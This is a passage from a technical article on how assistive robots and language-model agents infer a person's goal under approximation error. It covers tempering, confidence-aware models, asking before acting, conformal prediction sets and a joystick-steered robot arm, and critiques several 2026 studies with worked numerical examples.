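Tempering helped in three of the four cases, but each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. With small budgets, the tempered filter did worse on both AIME 2024 tests. This seems to contradict Giannone and colleagues' claim that tempering's advantage is greatest with small budgets.

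They also tried looking ahead by generating one more step for each particle and scoring it before resampling. This raised the average score in all four tests with another family of models by 0.6 to 2.2 points, but required an extra pass through the language model for every particle. An assistant can't see the person's next action in advance, but it can wait for that action before resampling. In the kitchen example, a filter that waited for the grinder before resampling would still have had its coffee particle.

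Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fix a score that is consistently wrong, and the same limit applies to inferring goals. When the assistant's search missed the locked door, it took ten steps west as evidence that the user wanted the book, with odds of 148 to 1. Halving the evidence from each step would reduce the odds to 12 to 1, which still favors the wrong goal, and someone who really wanted the book would have to walk twice as far to convince the assistant.

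Tempering the evidence itself makes more sense when the assistant would otherwise count the same cue many times. A single push on the blimp produces many position measurements that all reflect that push. Koley and colleagues therefore give each push a fixed total amount of evidence and divide it among the measurements, so a faster camera doesn't make the blimp's inferences more certain.

### Models that allow for being wrong

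A confidence-aware model infers β along with the goal. If the person's actions fit none of the goals, low values of β become more probable. The model then treats the person as less predictable, so its predictions spread out. For each pair of a goal and a value of β, the update is

P(β, g | a) ∝ P(β, g) P(a | s, β, g)

Researchers built these models to handle misspecification, such as when a pedestrian is heading somewhere the robot doesn't know about. They can also help when the approximation has lost the person's true goal. Suppose every particle has tea as the goal, the assistant gives a 10% chance to β = 0 (the person is acting unpredictably), and there are four possible actions. The probability that the person chooses the grinder is 0.01 if they are pursuing tea as modelled and 0.25 if they are unpredictable. Seeing them choose it raises the chance of β = 0 to 74%, and then seeing them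 choose a paper filter raises it to 99%. Tea is still the only goal the assistant considers, but it now has a reason to stop making tea.

Confidence-aware models help with approximation errors that make the person's behaviour surprising, but much less with errors that make a wrong goal explain that behaviour well. In the locked-door example, suppose the assistant initially considers β = 0 and β = 0.25 equally likely. After ten steps west, it is 90% sure that the goal is the book, down from 99.3% when β is fixed. But it also puts an 82% chance on its model describing the person well, so it has little indication that anything is wrong. After twenty steps, it is 99% sure that the goal is the book.

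Models that adapt online also take time to react. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how quickly such a model could become 90% sure that a pedestrian in a simulated bookshop was not heading for the door as assumed. Starting from even odds, the fastest possible detection took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person began, or two to six observations at one every 0.45 seconds. Detection took longest in cramped corners, where every path that avoided the shelves could also lead to the door. It also took longer when the model began with more trust in its assumptions. These times assume that the person moves in the most revealing way possible.

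Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, sped up the predictions by running them on a graphics processor. Their system simulates 8,192 possible futures for a person about 125 times a second. That is 300 times as fast as plain code on an ordinary processor, but only about 29 times as fast as compiled code on the same processor. It updates every combination of goal and β exactly and uses particles only to predict movement, so sampling can't delete a goal. A filter that also sampled β could lose the low values while the person moved predictably, and then be unable to lower β when the person did something unexpected.

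In tests with a real robot and up to five people, the wide predictions at first filled most of the free space, so the robot was too cautious. Lu and colleagues then ruled out fast movement for anyone standing still. They also reset the belief to even odds whenever someone left a goal, which is a simple form of rejuvenation. They still saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and people not behaving as modelled.

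### Waiting and asking

An assistant can also hold back until it has had time to find out what the person wants. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how long to wait for a self-driving car turning left at a junction while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. The car plans for both possibilities at first, then commits to one after the longest time it could need to become 90% sure which the driver will do. That worst case assumes the driver takes the least helpful of the reasonably likely actions.

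| When the car commits | Closest distance between cars | Distance left to the car's destination |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.73 m | 6.9 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | −0.76 m | 6.1 m |
| After the calculated worst case | 0.55 m | 3.4 m |

The last two rows are for a car that began with even odds. A negative distance means the cars collided. Waiting for the calculated time avoided collisions on average and got the car much closer to its destination than never committing did. But the calculation assumes exact updating with the correct model. A filter that has lost the true goal can reach 90% confidence in the wrong one well before that time.

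Asking has a similar weakness if the assistant asks only when its confidence is low. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) adds other reasons to ask, in a system for language-model agents that handle email, calendars and files. The system asks if its confidence in the leading goal is low or another goal comes close. It can also ask if a necessary detail is missing, the request uses a vague verb such as "handle", or the next step would send, delete or share something. These last three triggers don't depend on the assistant's confidence, so they still work when that confidence is misplaced.

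Across 120 tasks and seven language models, agents that always acted on their best guess completed the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs. With the new system, that rate fell to 2.5% overall and from 46.8% to 2.1% on ambiguous requests. On clear requests, the new system asked an unnecessary question in 16.8% of runs and pursued the wrong goal in 5%, while a simpler method that picked the goal whose description best matched the request never pursued the wrong one. The results don't separate the effect of the confidence thresholds from that of the other signals. The true goal was always on the system's list, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing.

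### Acting so that the person reveals the goal

An assistant can sometimes learn the goal without asking by leaving the most revealing step to the person. In the kitchen, someone filling the kettle could be making tea or coffee, but someone opening the tea tin is probably making tea. The assistant can help by fetching a mug and leave the tin alone while it waits for better evidence.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, turn this idea into a planning method. They score a situation s, after a history H of earlier actions, by how much the goals disagree about what the person will do next:

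M(s, H) = Σ_{g<g′} D( P(a | s, H, g), P(a | s, H, g′) )

where D measures the difference between two distributions and the sum runs over all pairs of goals. M doesn't depend on how probable the assistant thinks each goal is. An assistant that is falsely certain of tea would therefore still see the value of watching who opens the tin, provided that coffee is on its list. The version for cooking gives up some of this protection, because it scores future actions by how much they would change the robot's belief.

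In simulations of a person and a robot taking turns to cook one of 30 recipes, the method needed an average of 0.7 steps more than the usual 18.7. A method that sought as much information as possible needed 7.0 extra steps, partly because it took overly specific actions, and one that simply followed its current belief needed 11.0. The simulated cooks always followed one of the recipes the robot had trained on, so these tests left out most of the unexpected things a real person might do.

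Planning ahead like this takes a lot of computation. The robot considered the five most likely actions at each of four steps, which makes up to 625 possible sequences, and two more steps would raise that to 15,625. This approach may also suit some people badly, because it leaves the most distinctive steps to the person, who may have wanted help with them.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the assistant's single best guess with a set of goals that contains the true one at a chosen rate. That rate holds even if the assistant's probabilities are badly wrong, so the method is a natural safeguard against approximation error.

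The designer runs the assistant on n people whose goals are known and gives each person a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to their true goal. The designer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, for a 90% guarantee, uses the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. For each new person, the set contains every goal whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

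Suppose 100 people fill a kettle, and the assistant's shortcut gives tea a probability of 0.97, coffee 0.02 and soup 0.01. Each person's score is one minus the probability of the drink they want. About 59 people want tea and score 0.03, 29 want coffee and score 0.98, and 12 want soup and score 0.99. For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the 91st lowest score, 0.99, so the set contains all three drinks and the assistant should ask. For an 80% guarantee, the cutoff is 0.98 and the set is tea and coffee, so the assistant could safely fetch a mug. The shortcut's false 97% does no harm here, because the exact posterior ranks the drinks in the same order and would give the same sets.

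But the method can't restore information that the inference has lost. If a filter gives the true goal zero probability for more than about a tenth of the test group, the 90% set has to include every goal on the list. If the true goal isn't on the list, no set can contain it.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new person could equally well have been one of the people in the test group. This assumption fails if the assistant moves to a household with different habits, or if people start to behave differently because of its help. The recorded goals must also be what people really wanted, not just the drinks they accepted.

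Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over everyone, so it can hide a high error rate in the cases that matter most. Suppose the assistant asks whenever the set contains several goals and acts whenever it contains one. Suppose also that the set contains several goals on 80% of mornings and always includes the true one, while on the other 20% it contains a single goal that is right half the time. The overall rate is then exactly 90%, yet half of the actions the assistant takes without asking are wrong. The guarantee also applies to only one set at a time. An assistant that makes a new set after every action has many chances to exclude the true goal, unless the designer sets the cutoff using whole interactions.

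### A robot arm with several safeguards at once

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model proposes goals, such as "open the oven", from a description of the scene, so nobody has to give the robot a list. The robot then groups proposals that mean the same thing. Each group becomes a particle whose starting weight is its share of the proposals.

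The robot stops collecting proposals when their estimated coverage reaches 95%. The estimate is

C = 1 − f₁ / n

where n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of goals that have come up only once. Suppose 20 proposals contain "pick up the sponge" nine times, "open the oven" six times, "pour the coffee" four times and "push the microwave" once. C is 0.95, so the robot stops, drops the microwave and keeps the other three.

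Coverage measures how likely the language model's next proposal is to repeat an earlier one, not how likely the list is to contain the user's goal. It can reach 95% even if the model never proposes wiping the table. By the formula, coverage is already 100% if the first two proposals agree, even though the list then has only one goal.

The robot then compares the joystick movement with the movement it would make for each goal, and raises the weight of the goals that match. It does this continuously, so one long push counts as evidence many times. To limit the effect, no goal's weight can exceed 0.95. If each further step provides 0.5 nats of evidence against the leading goal, these are the numbers of steps the robot needs to reconsider:

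| Starting belief | Steps until it falls below 80% | Steps to return to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 6 |
| 99.99% | 16 | 19 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

The cap makes a wrong belief easier to correct, but it doesn't prevent one, and it gives no probability to a goal that isn't on the list. It also discards good evidence, since a robot that should be 99.9% sure reports 95%. If a mistake is more than twenty times as bad as a question, a capped assistant that weighs the two would always ask.

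The robot helps only when its belief in a goal is above 0.8. Even then, its own command makes up a tenth of the arm's movement, and the user always controls the gripper. If the user steers right at full speed and the robot wrongly steers left at full speed, the arm still moves right at 80% of full speed. A share that grew with the robot's confidence, as in the earlier blending example, could move the arm left. The fixed share protects the user however wrong the belief is, but it also limits the help when the belief is right.

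Finally, the robot doesn't help if the user's movement points more than 90 degrees away from the direction that each listed goal would require. It also sends the rejected goals to the language model so that the next proposals can differ. The test detects some cases where the user's goal is missing from the list, but a wrong goal passes if its direction is within 90 degrees of the user's movement. If five wrong goals lay in random directions, all five would fail the test at a given moment only about 3% of the time.

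Twelve people used the arm for household tasks such as opening a cabinet, and compared it with three alternatives. The first was plain joystick control. The second, SAPS, blends the user's commands with those of a trained robot model, and users told it their goal aloud. The third, CASPER, also predicts goals with a language model, but it selects one goal and then carries out the task by itself.

On tasks the researchers had prepared the systems for, the new method succeeded more often and finished sooner than SAPS and CASPER. It was about as successful and as fast as plain joystick control, but people spent less time steering. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred it. Some complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with the wrong goal, the kind of confident mistake the safeguards are meant to prevent. On unfamiliar tasks, users had to steer the arm the whole way on the first attempt,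 and every trial succeeded by the third.

The study doesn't show which safeguards mattered. Fu and colleagues didn't test the cap separately, and they measured how often the robot predicted the right goal but not whether its beliefs were calibrated. CASPER differs from the new method both in how it infers goals and in how much control it takes. SAPS did worse even though users told it what they wanted, so better goal inference can't be the whole explanation.
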